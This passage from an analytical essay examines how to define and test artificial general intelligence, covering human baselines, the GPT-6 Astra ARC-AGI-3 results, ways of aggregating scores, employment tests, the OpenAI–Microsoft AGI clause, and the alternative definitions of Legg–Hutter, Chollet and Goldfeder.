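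Even a well-known test can have an unclear human baseline. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Its website puts average human performance at 60 per cent, but a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, could not establish which set of puzzles this figure refers to. In the published results for the easier training puzzles, an average of about 6.4 people out of nine or ten solved each one, but those results seem to cover only around 350 of the 1,000 puzzles. It is therefore unclear what it means for a model to pass the human average on this test.

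Better reporting would take little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and how much time they had. They also have to report any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as the results of earlier models.

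### Whether "human" is a fixed standard

Some critics think even a carefully chosen sample of people would not provide a clear standard. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition because "human" is not a well-defined point of comparison. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine people's abilities, or how much time and other resources to allow.

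This is a strong objection to the bare phrase. It is a much weaker one to a standard like Burnell's, because a stated sample, doing stated tasks under stated conditions, does provide a reference point. Majumdar's own formalism shows how. He counts an agent $A$ as succeeding at a task $\tau$, with a budget $B$ for time, computing power and other resources, if its performance reaches a threshold:

$$\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta$$

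He leaves the threshold $\theta$ for the evaluator to set. An evaluator can give the task to 1,000 people and use their median score as $\theta$. The claim that the machine meets this threshold is then true or false, however much the 1,000 scores vary. Majumdar allows for a case in which someone has fixed a representative baseline, but he then relies on a different objection, that humans are not general.

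He also calls the human standard a sociological comparison rather than a definition. It is a comparison, but comparisons with people can become exact standards. "Normal" eyesight began as a judgement about what a healthy eye can make out, and opticians now test it with letters of a fixed size at a fixed distance. That standard is unambiguous even though many people see better or worse than it.

An evaluator could pick Norwegian pensioners or Olympiad medallists and get an equally definite threshold from either, so a definite threshold doesn't show that the sample was the right one to choose. The choice has to depend on what the target is for, and people with different purposes can reasonably choose differently, provided they say what they chose.

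A definition of human-level capability also needs to specify the date of the human population it uses. Scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, in a generation. After a rise that large, someone at the median would have been at about the 84th percentile of their parents' generation, so a machine whose scores stayed the same could fall below human level over thirty years.

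## Scoring a system and judging a claim of AGI

Once someone has chosen the functions, the comparison group and the level, a judge still has to decide whether a particular machine meets them. This question came up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

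Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test, so it isn't obvious what would show either of them wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era to a first phone that lacked most of what phones do now. Brockman probably meant that, but nobody could check such a claim for several years. Huang's statement is simpler, and someone could test it after supplying the definition he left out.

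A judge who wants to do that has five jobs:

1. Fix exactly which system the claim is about.
2. Test that system on every function in the target.
3. Combine the results, or decide not to.
4. Look for substitutes that hide a missing function.
5. Settle who gives the verdict.

### Where the system ends

People usually use a language model inside a harness, and Astra's most famous result depends heavily on which harness it used.

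The result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a way to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

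| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures people quote, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best from each column. Astra did better on the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than on the highest setting without it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states the obvious objection in its title. The objection has some force, because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But the Provider Adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It only stops the system from discarding Astra's own thoughts between moves. The human players never had that handicap, because someone halfway through a maze remembers what she was trying to do without having to write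 it down.

Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the bare model wouldn't measure how the product performs in use. They admit the odd consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. That seems acceptable for a definition based on what a machine can do. But the claim then has to be about Astra with the Provider Adapter, and the judge has to use that same combination in every other test.

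ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight guards and predict how patrols would move. A company could quote results from this harness for games, and from two others for office work and for answering questions. Someone who combined those results to judge a claim of AGI could end up scoring a machine that nobody has built, because no single system had done all three.

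The same problem arises with several models. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do. OpenAI could enter both models as one system, but that system would need a way to choose which model handles each problem, and the judge should test that too.

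### Testing every function

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their test questions private and to have an independent third party audit the questions and results. A system that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability being tested. They also want each faculty tested with several kinds of task, because a task's format can itself raise or lower the score.

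Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test, and suggest rewording questions to see whether a model's score drops. They also define their standard by describing tasks and giving examples, rather than by a fixed set of questions, and let graders use the best tests available at the time. This should make the standard harder to game, but it leaves much of the grading to judgement, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

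Astra has taken many tests, but they cover some functions much better than others. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The listed results mostly concern reasoning, software, science and professional work. A judge would learn a lot from them about Astra's mathematics, but very little about whether it can follow a rhythm, negotiate, or recall a conversation from last week.

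AGI Society also compared the evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do jobs that people are paid for. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. For the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game, the comparison has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

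Some of the proposed tests would require a robot body. Astra doesn't have one, which counts against it only if the target includes movement. None of the tests is generally accepted. The one with the clearest pass mark comes from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The threshold of eight is arbitrary, but a judge can check whether a system has met it. Marcus referred to this test in his reply to Huang.

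About 500 members of the public played ARC Prize's games before the launch. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win. But it says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

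### Combining the scores

A judge who has tested every function may want to combine the scores into one number. The best-known example is the "AGI score" that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. The table shows the percentages that two OpenAI models earned in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
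| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes most of the improvement to GPT-5's handling of images and sound, its mathematics, and the much larger amount of text it could take in at once. These figures are historical and don't directly measure Astra. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the old table.

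The figures remain useful for showing how much a total depends on the method. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the total is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GPT-5 scores 57 per cent when the ten domains are weighted equally. A judge who thinks speed is a property of the hardware can drop it, which raises the total to $540/9 = 60$. A judge who thinks lasting memory is especially important might give memory storage 20 per cent of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other nine domains, which lowers the total to about 51. The older version of CHC theory, which treats storage and retrieval as a single domain, would give 61. If a judge may give each domain any weight from 5 to 15 per cent, she can produce any total between 43.5 and 70.5 with the same test results.

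Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, credits them with taking their domains from a theory that an AI company can't revise to suit itself. It adds that the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the way of combining scores are still discretionary and can affect the decision.

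Changing the weights would change GPT-5's total but not the verdict, however, as long as every domain keeps some weight. Hendrycks and colleagues count only 100 per cent as AGI, which requires full marks in all ten domains. The weights do affect descriptions such as "more than halfway to AGI", and they would affect the verdict if the pass mark were lower. With a pass mark of 90, a machine could pass with perfect scores in nine domains and no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the cognitive profile (the separate scores) alongside it.

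Another response is to use an average that punishes weaknesses. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{10})^{1/10}$$

One zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 falls from 57 to 0. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for something between these extremes. A general intelligence should be competent at everything essential, he says, because abilities depend on each other. His measure uses a family of averages,

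$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where a lower $p$ punishes unevenness more. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the ordinary average ($p = 1$) is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as $p$ approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean ($p = -1$) is 18. Fourati takes the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. (He starts from a slightly higher ordinary total of 58 for GPT-5.)

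Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a full score to keep this measure's formula from breaking down, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16 instead of 0. Replacing zeros with a thousandth would have given about 31, and with a trillionth about 4. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between these replacements, so the 16 depends mostly on which one is used. Fourati's overall measure is less sensitive to this choice, but it would still rise from 24 to about 29 with a thousandth.

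The geometric mean can also exaggerate a small improvement. Fourati imagines a later model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 per cent on memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by three points to 61, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55. A judge who divides the functions more finely is also likely to find more zeros. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would reduce its hearing score from 60 per cent to nearly zero, even though the model can transcribe a lecture.

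Fourati supports the 24 per cent figure with outside evidence, noting that it is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10 and 18 per cent in two configurations. This evidence is weak because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and GPT-5's mathematics score would have matched some other test just as well.

He is right that an average can hide a missing function, but setting a low minimum score for each function would reveal it more simply, without requiring the judge to weigh mathematics against memory.

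A single score also has limited uses, however it is calculated. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes a score that describes what a system did on some questions from one that predicts what it will do elsewhere. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics describe its answers to a set of problems. Predicting whether it could keep a company's accounts for a year requires results from similar work. Burnell and colleagues agree that their tests of separate faculties can't replace tests on complete, realistic tasks.

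### Substitutes for a missing function

Even a full set of scores can be misleading if a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". Their main example is a very large context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. If a programmer gives a model an entire codebase at the start of each session, the model will seem to remember the project, although it is reading everything again.

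A long context window is a limited substitute for long-term memory. Suppose an office assistant receives 50,000 tokens of email, documents and meeting notes each working day, and its context window holds a million. The window is full after 20 working days, about when a new employee starts to be useful. A long context also takes a lot of computation to process, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it can overload the mechanisms a model uses to find relevant information.

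Their other example is internet search. A model that tends to invent facts will make fewer mistakes if it can look them up. They think search conceals two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can keep updating. Search helps with the first if the fact is available somewhere. But the model can't use search to find out what a customer said on the phone last Tuesday unless someone wrote it down.

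There is a good case that these methods aren't cheating, since the usual definition of AGI concerns only what a machine can do. People also use substitutes legitimately. A doctor may check a dose in a handbook, and someone with a poor sense of direction can learn a route by its landmarks. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other programs where they are weak, and Agüera y Arcas sees this as part of why language gives access to ever broader abilities. If the office assistant remembered everything it needed for ten years by rereading its files, its employer would have no reason to care how it did so.

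This argument seems right, but it covers only substitutes that work. A judge can check whether a substitute works by testing the function under the conditions in which people rely on it. For memory, she could teach the system something in March, give it three months of other work, and see whether it uses the lesson in June without a reminder. She should test a skill as well as a fact, since skills are harder to put into notes. A system that passes has the function, whatever produced it, but one that passes only when the test takes an afternoon is relying on a contortion.

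By this rule, the Provider Adapter counts as a memory for the length of a game because it did what the game required. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra would remember the game a month later.

The distinction still matters to a builder when two systems get the same score. If she needs a system that keeps learning, a larger context window won't help her. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that anyone who mistakes a contortion for the real ability will expect AGI too soon. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

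### The argument over Astra

Some people who applied a stated standard to Astra found that it passed, at least narrowly. The consultancy Forrester has a scale for AGI whose first stage is "competent". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* places Astra just over the threshold on two of the three criteria. Astra more than met the third, tool-building, because it wrote new tools when Forrester had only required it to combine existing ones. It could also teach itself, but only within a single session. Forrester's title is therefore generous, but readers can see the basis for it and disagree. Agüera y Arcas needs no new evidence, since he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models.

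Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A single such failure would refute the claim that Astra can do everything a human mind can, but not the weaker claim that it can do most of it. Huang didn't say which he meant. Walsh also thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that no single test will ever cover all of it. Goertzel, who uses Astra in his own work, told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark.

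OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are the right ones, but without an agreed standard, nobody has shown either that Astra is an AGI or that it isn't.

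Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

### Who gives the verdict

Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells Astra, and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run it. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he based that earlier claim on the popularity of AI agents. These facts don't make Huang wrong, but they are a good reason to seek an independent opinion.

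For several years, deciding whether a system was AGI had legal consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this clause from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible, so they needed a definition both would accept. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but lawyers could dispute the meaning of that for years.

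Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

This test has advantages in a contract, because accountants can estimate profits and nobody has to define attention. But it is hardly a test of a mind, since the same system could pass or fail depending on its price, its competitors and the cost of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also be worth billions. A machine with every human ability could also fail the test if it was so easy to copy that nobody made much profit from it.

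In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members still need a standard to apply, and their independence won't resolve disagreements about whether a human mind is the right one. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were both unchanged.

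Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the arrangement with fixed end dates and a cap on payments. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI would continue to pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A source cited by Quartz (2026) put the share at 20 per cent. Quartz explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what it is owed. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era that September, no payment or licence in the published terms still depended on whether AGI had been reached.

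## Keeping, replacing or dropping the human-mind target

OpenAI can leave AGI undefined now that no contract depends on the word. When a reporter asked at the Astra briefing whether the company was formally declaring that it had built AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes the remark and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't explain what AGI is.

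The human mind may be a good enough target for a mission. A builder who finds it too vague has to decide whether to aim at it anyway, aim at something more exact, or stop aiming at AGI.

### A destination to steer by

An advantage of using the human mind as the target is that nearly everyone accepts it as an example of general intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject this standard, Morris's group and Hendrycks's group both defend it because the human mind is the only example of general intelligence we have.

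An example can also give a direction before anyone has worked out the details. A driver going from Chicago to the Bay Area doesn't have to choose between Oakland and Palo Alto at the start, because the route is the same for most of the 2,000 miles. The choice matters more near the end, when a driver who still hasn't decided may pay a toll to cross a bridge she didn't need.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument in 2026. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI programs recognised postcodes or detected credit card fraud, anyone who said "AGI" clearly meant something much broader. Toner thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One person may now use the term for a 2025 model with a few tools, and another for a machine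 that could run civilisation without humans.

AI's abilities have developed very unevenly, so it could meet some definitions of AGI years before others. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met them all at about the same time. The choice of definition affects what a laboratory works on next. If its model is excellent at mathematics but forgets every conversation, the laboratory could work on memory, robot hands or bookkeeping. The goal of matching a human mind is a reason to work on all three, so it doesn't help the laboratory choose among them.

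Toner suggests naming the event one has in mind, such as AI doing all AI research by itself, no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips, or becoming as adaptable as humans. These descriptions are clearer than "AGI", although the last one still doesn't specify which humans.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even an agreed threshold would help. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they argue that a company's announcement of AGI, on any definition, would give businesses, developers and policymakers nothing to act on. The old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was an exception, but only because it specified the consequences.

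### Paid work instead of a mind

Another option is to ask what a machine can get done and ignore what is inside a mind. Nilsson's 2005 employment test, as reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample included paralegals, dishwashers, roofers' helpers, and marriage and family counsellors. He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

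OpenAI's Charter requires a machine to outperform people, but only at "most economically valuable work". Nilsson requires the machine to handle more of the work, but would accept one that was good enough.

This approach has an advantage over a list of faculties, because a job tests whether the functions work together. A paralegal with a superb memory will still do the job badly if they can't tell which document matters. An employer can also judge the results without a theory of the mind.

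However, nobody can test "work" in general, so testers have to choose a list of jobs, much as they would have had to choose the missing list of functions. Nilsson's slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), sample jobs from a list of more than 1,500. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of valuable work, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 more tasks from 36 other occupations, including purchasing managers and bioinformatics scientists. These tasks take an expert a median of four hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

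Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, also want to measure valuable work, but they think it is a mistake to choose jobs by their share of GDP. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors that get a high return from the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance.

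It is also unclear how finely to divide a job. Dorsey points out that O*NET, the US government's system for describing occupations, describes the same activity at several levels, from general to very specific, and that the abilities it seems to require can change with the level. For example, "dealing with the public" suggests social skill, while "explaining a late refund to an angry caller" also requires arithmetic, a memory of the company's rules and some self-control. If a machine fails at this job, its builder has to find out which of these it lacks, which again requires a list of functions.

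Even with a settled list of jobs, "most" is ambiguous. In a town with 50 drivers and ten workers in each of five other jobs, a machine that can do everything except drive can do five of the six jobs, or 83 per cent. But it can do the work of only half the workers, and if drivers earn twice as much as everyone else, that work accounts for a third of the wages.

The list of jobs also needs a date. Most people in 1800 worked in farming, so tractors and combine harvesters would score fairly well on an employment test from that year. As machines take over a task, people usually move to work that machines can't do. A test that keeps updating its list could therefore stay out of reach however capable machines become.

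Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* turns the standard into a hiring test, which an AI meets if an employer would prefer it to a human for almost any job. This test is easy to understand, but people hire for reasons other than ability. Parents might want a human nanny even if a machine were better at every part of the job, and a law might require a human notary.

Still, a single employer can run a fairly good employment test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the evaluators applied the standards they expect of human work. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the grading rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2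 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that none of six models met the organisation's employee standard. Epoch AI can learn a good deal from that result about whom to hire, but it is very weak evidence about machines that do physical work such as washing dishes.

### Universal intelligence

Nobody can do most of the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list, though many people could learn a good number of them. Nilsson wanted AI researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than a separate program for each job. This suggests replacing the list with a principle that explains why a mind can do so many things.

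Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious such principle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions, such as a maze or a stock market. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{e \in E} 2^{-K(e)}\, V_e^{\pi}$$

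The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V_e^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $e$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(e)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game with a 2-bit program and a maze with a 5-bit one. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights are $1/4$ and $1/32$. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B expects 0.6 and 1.0:

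$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.1) \approx 0.23$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{32}(1.0) \approx 0.18$$

A counts as more intelligent, although it is nearly helpless in the maze. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the game 5. A would then score 0.05 and B 0.27. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but here a difference of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

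Nobody can calculate the full score. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest, a researcher would have to check that no shorter program simulates the same environment, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce the right output or run forever. So finding a short program shows only that $K(e)$ is no larger than that program's length. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Hutter had already described AIXI, an agent that would get the highest possible score, but it is uncomputable for much the same reason.

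Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, because no machine with finite resources could be good at every computable task. This isn't quite fair, since the formula gives most of the weight to simple environments, so an agent can score well while failing at almost everything else. But that weighting is a problem for anyone who wants a useful machine. If simulating a hospital takes a program just 1,000 bits longer than simulating noughts and crosses, the hospital counts for $2^{1000}$ times less.

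A defender could reply that an agent that learns well in every simple environment would probably learn its way around a hospital too, but a builder would still want to test it there. Legg and Hutter also give no score at which a machine becomes an AGI. Their formula is less useful to a builder as a target than for its idea that a general agent should favour simple explanations and test them.

### Learning with little practice

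François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging machines by skill alone. A developer can buy skill at chess with enough training data or by writing chess knowledge into the program. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form,

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

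Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Difficulty depends on how much the test differs from the practice.

Suppose two systems learn the same card game equally well, and both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 900 units of practice and the other needs 100. Their denominators (prior knowledge plus practice) are 1,000 and 200, so the second is five times as efficient. But if the second system's training data included thousands of descriptions of the game, it might really have started with 1,900 units of knowledge. Its denominator would then be 2,000, making it half as efficient as the first. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so an outside judge often can't tell which calculation is right.

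This definition tells a builder more than the human-mind definition does. It makes learning central and counts against a machine that needs far more data than a child to learn the same thing. It leaves the range of tasks to be specified, and in practice Chollet wants tasks that humans can do, because he thinks we should benchmark progress against human intelligence. He has also said that AGI will exist when nobody can make a benchmark that is easy for humans and impossible for AI. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results removed one obvious candidate for such a benchmark. This criterion gives a clear way to test a claim of AGI, but it again uses humans as the standard.

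### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Chollet's emphasis on learning but want to drop the comparison with people. Their target is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

They call SAI practical because researchers can measure speed. That is true for a single task if the judge knows how skilled the machine was at the start. Comparing machines across several tasks is harder because the result depends on how much each task counts. Suppose machine A learns tax law in 2 days and welding in 20, while machine B takes 10 days and 4. If the tasks are equally important, B is faster, with an average of 7 days against 11. If law matters nine times as much as welding, A is faster, with a weighted average of 3.8 days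 against 9.4.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. They say a machine with limited resources does better by concentrating on one problem, and that training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at all of them. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers built it for that task. They conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to different AIs.

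Astra is an awkward case for this view, since a single model has strong results in mathematics, software and operating a computer. Its proponents could answer that such models specialise internally, as they say of networks that send different inputs to different experts. But that answer makes the advice much less useful to a builder, because one machine that handles both protein folding and laundry would then be acceptable as long as it had suitably specialised parts.

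They would otherwise combine specialists into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". This is sensible, but nobody has a general method for engineering that coordination. Their target doesn't dictate an architecture, although they favour world models and self-supervised learning (training in which the answers come from the data itself, as when a network predicts a missing part of an image). Adopting SAI therefore wouldn't remove the need to specify how a mind's parts work together.

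### Are people general?

The case for SAI depends partly on the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Goldfeder and colleagues think people confuse two ideas. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, walking and understanding what she sees. The other is that humans can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both ideas circular, because people choose human activities as the measure of generality and then find that humans are general.

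They point to Moravec's paradox: walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. Evolution made us good at whatever our ancestors needed to survive. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. This is a fair warning to anyone who lists mental functions, since the list's author has the same blind spots.

Hassabis and Musk defended the generality of brains in December 2025, and Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, while a general one would only need to be able, in principle, to learn any computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues say they aren't confusing the two, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence.

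Their main argument is that real people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. For example, a rule might give a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are about a billion sets of answers, and a typical rule has no pattern, so a person would have to memorise the verdicts one by one. This would take 34 years at one verdict per second, without sleep.

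The argument is correct, but it gives no reason to think humans are unusually narrow. No machine could learn a patternless rule from a few examples either, because the verdicts it had seen would give it no information about the others. Such rules therefore show that no learner, human or machine, is universal.

The chess example is better, since chess has patterns that programs exploit and people miss. But it concerns how well people play, while Hassabis was talking about the range of things they can learn. Magnus Carlsen's brain did not evolve for chess, yet he learned to play it very well. A family doctor practises general medicine without being the best surgeon in the country. Humans are fairly general in that ordinary sense, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that we can learn "a wide range of incredible things". The two sides seem to disagree mostly about how well one must do something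 for it to count towards generality.

### "Important" compared with "human"

SAI's supporters describe its scope in two ways. The formal definition covers "any task humans can do", which is at least as broad as Hassabis's standard, while the paper's abstract says "anything important that we can do". A system limited to important tasks might be easier to build, but only if someone can specify which tasks are important.

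Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't precisely defined utility or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria, and say the choice hardly affects their arguments. That may be true of their arguments against AGI, but the choice matters a great deal to a builder because it determines what the machine has to learn.

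"Anything human" is in one way better specified than a target limited to important abilities. A researcher can ask some people to try recognising a friend by her walk and so find out whether humans can do it, although the answer may depend on which people she asks. No similar experiment shows whether this ability is important. Judging importance by economic value would exclude most of what parents do for their children, because nobody pays them for it. Judging it by societal agreement would require a vote, and a later vote could give a different result.

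The word "important" works much better for a builder with a particular purpose. A hospital that wants a machine to read scans knows which mistakes would harm patients, and can rank tasks accordingly. But then the hospital's purpose determines the target, and the word adds nothing.

### Giving up AGI as a goal

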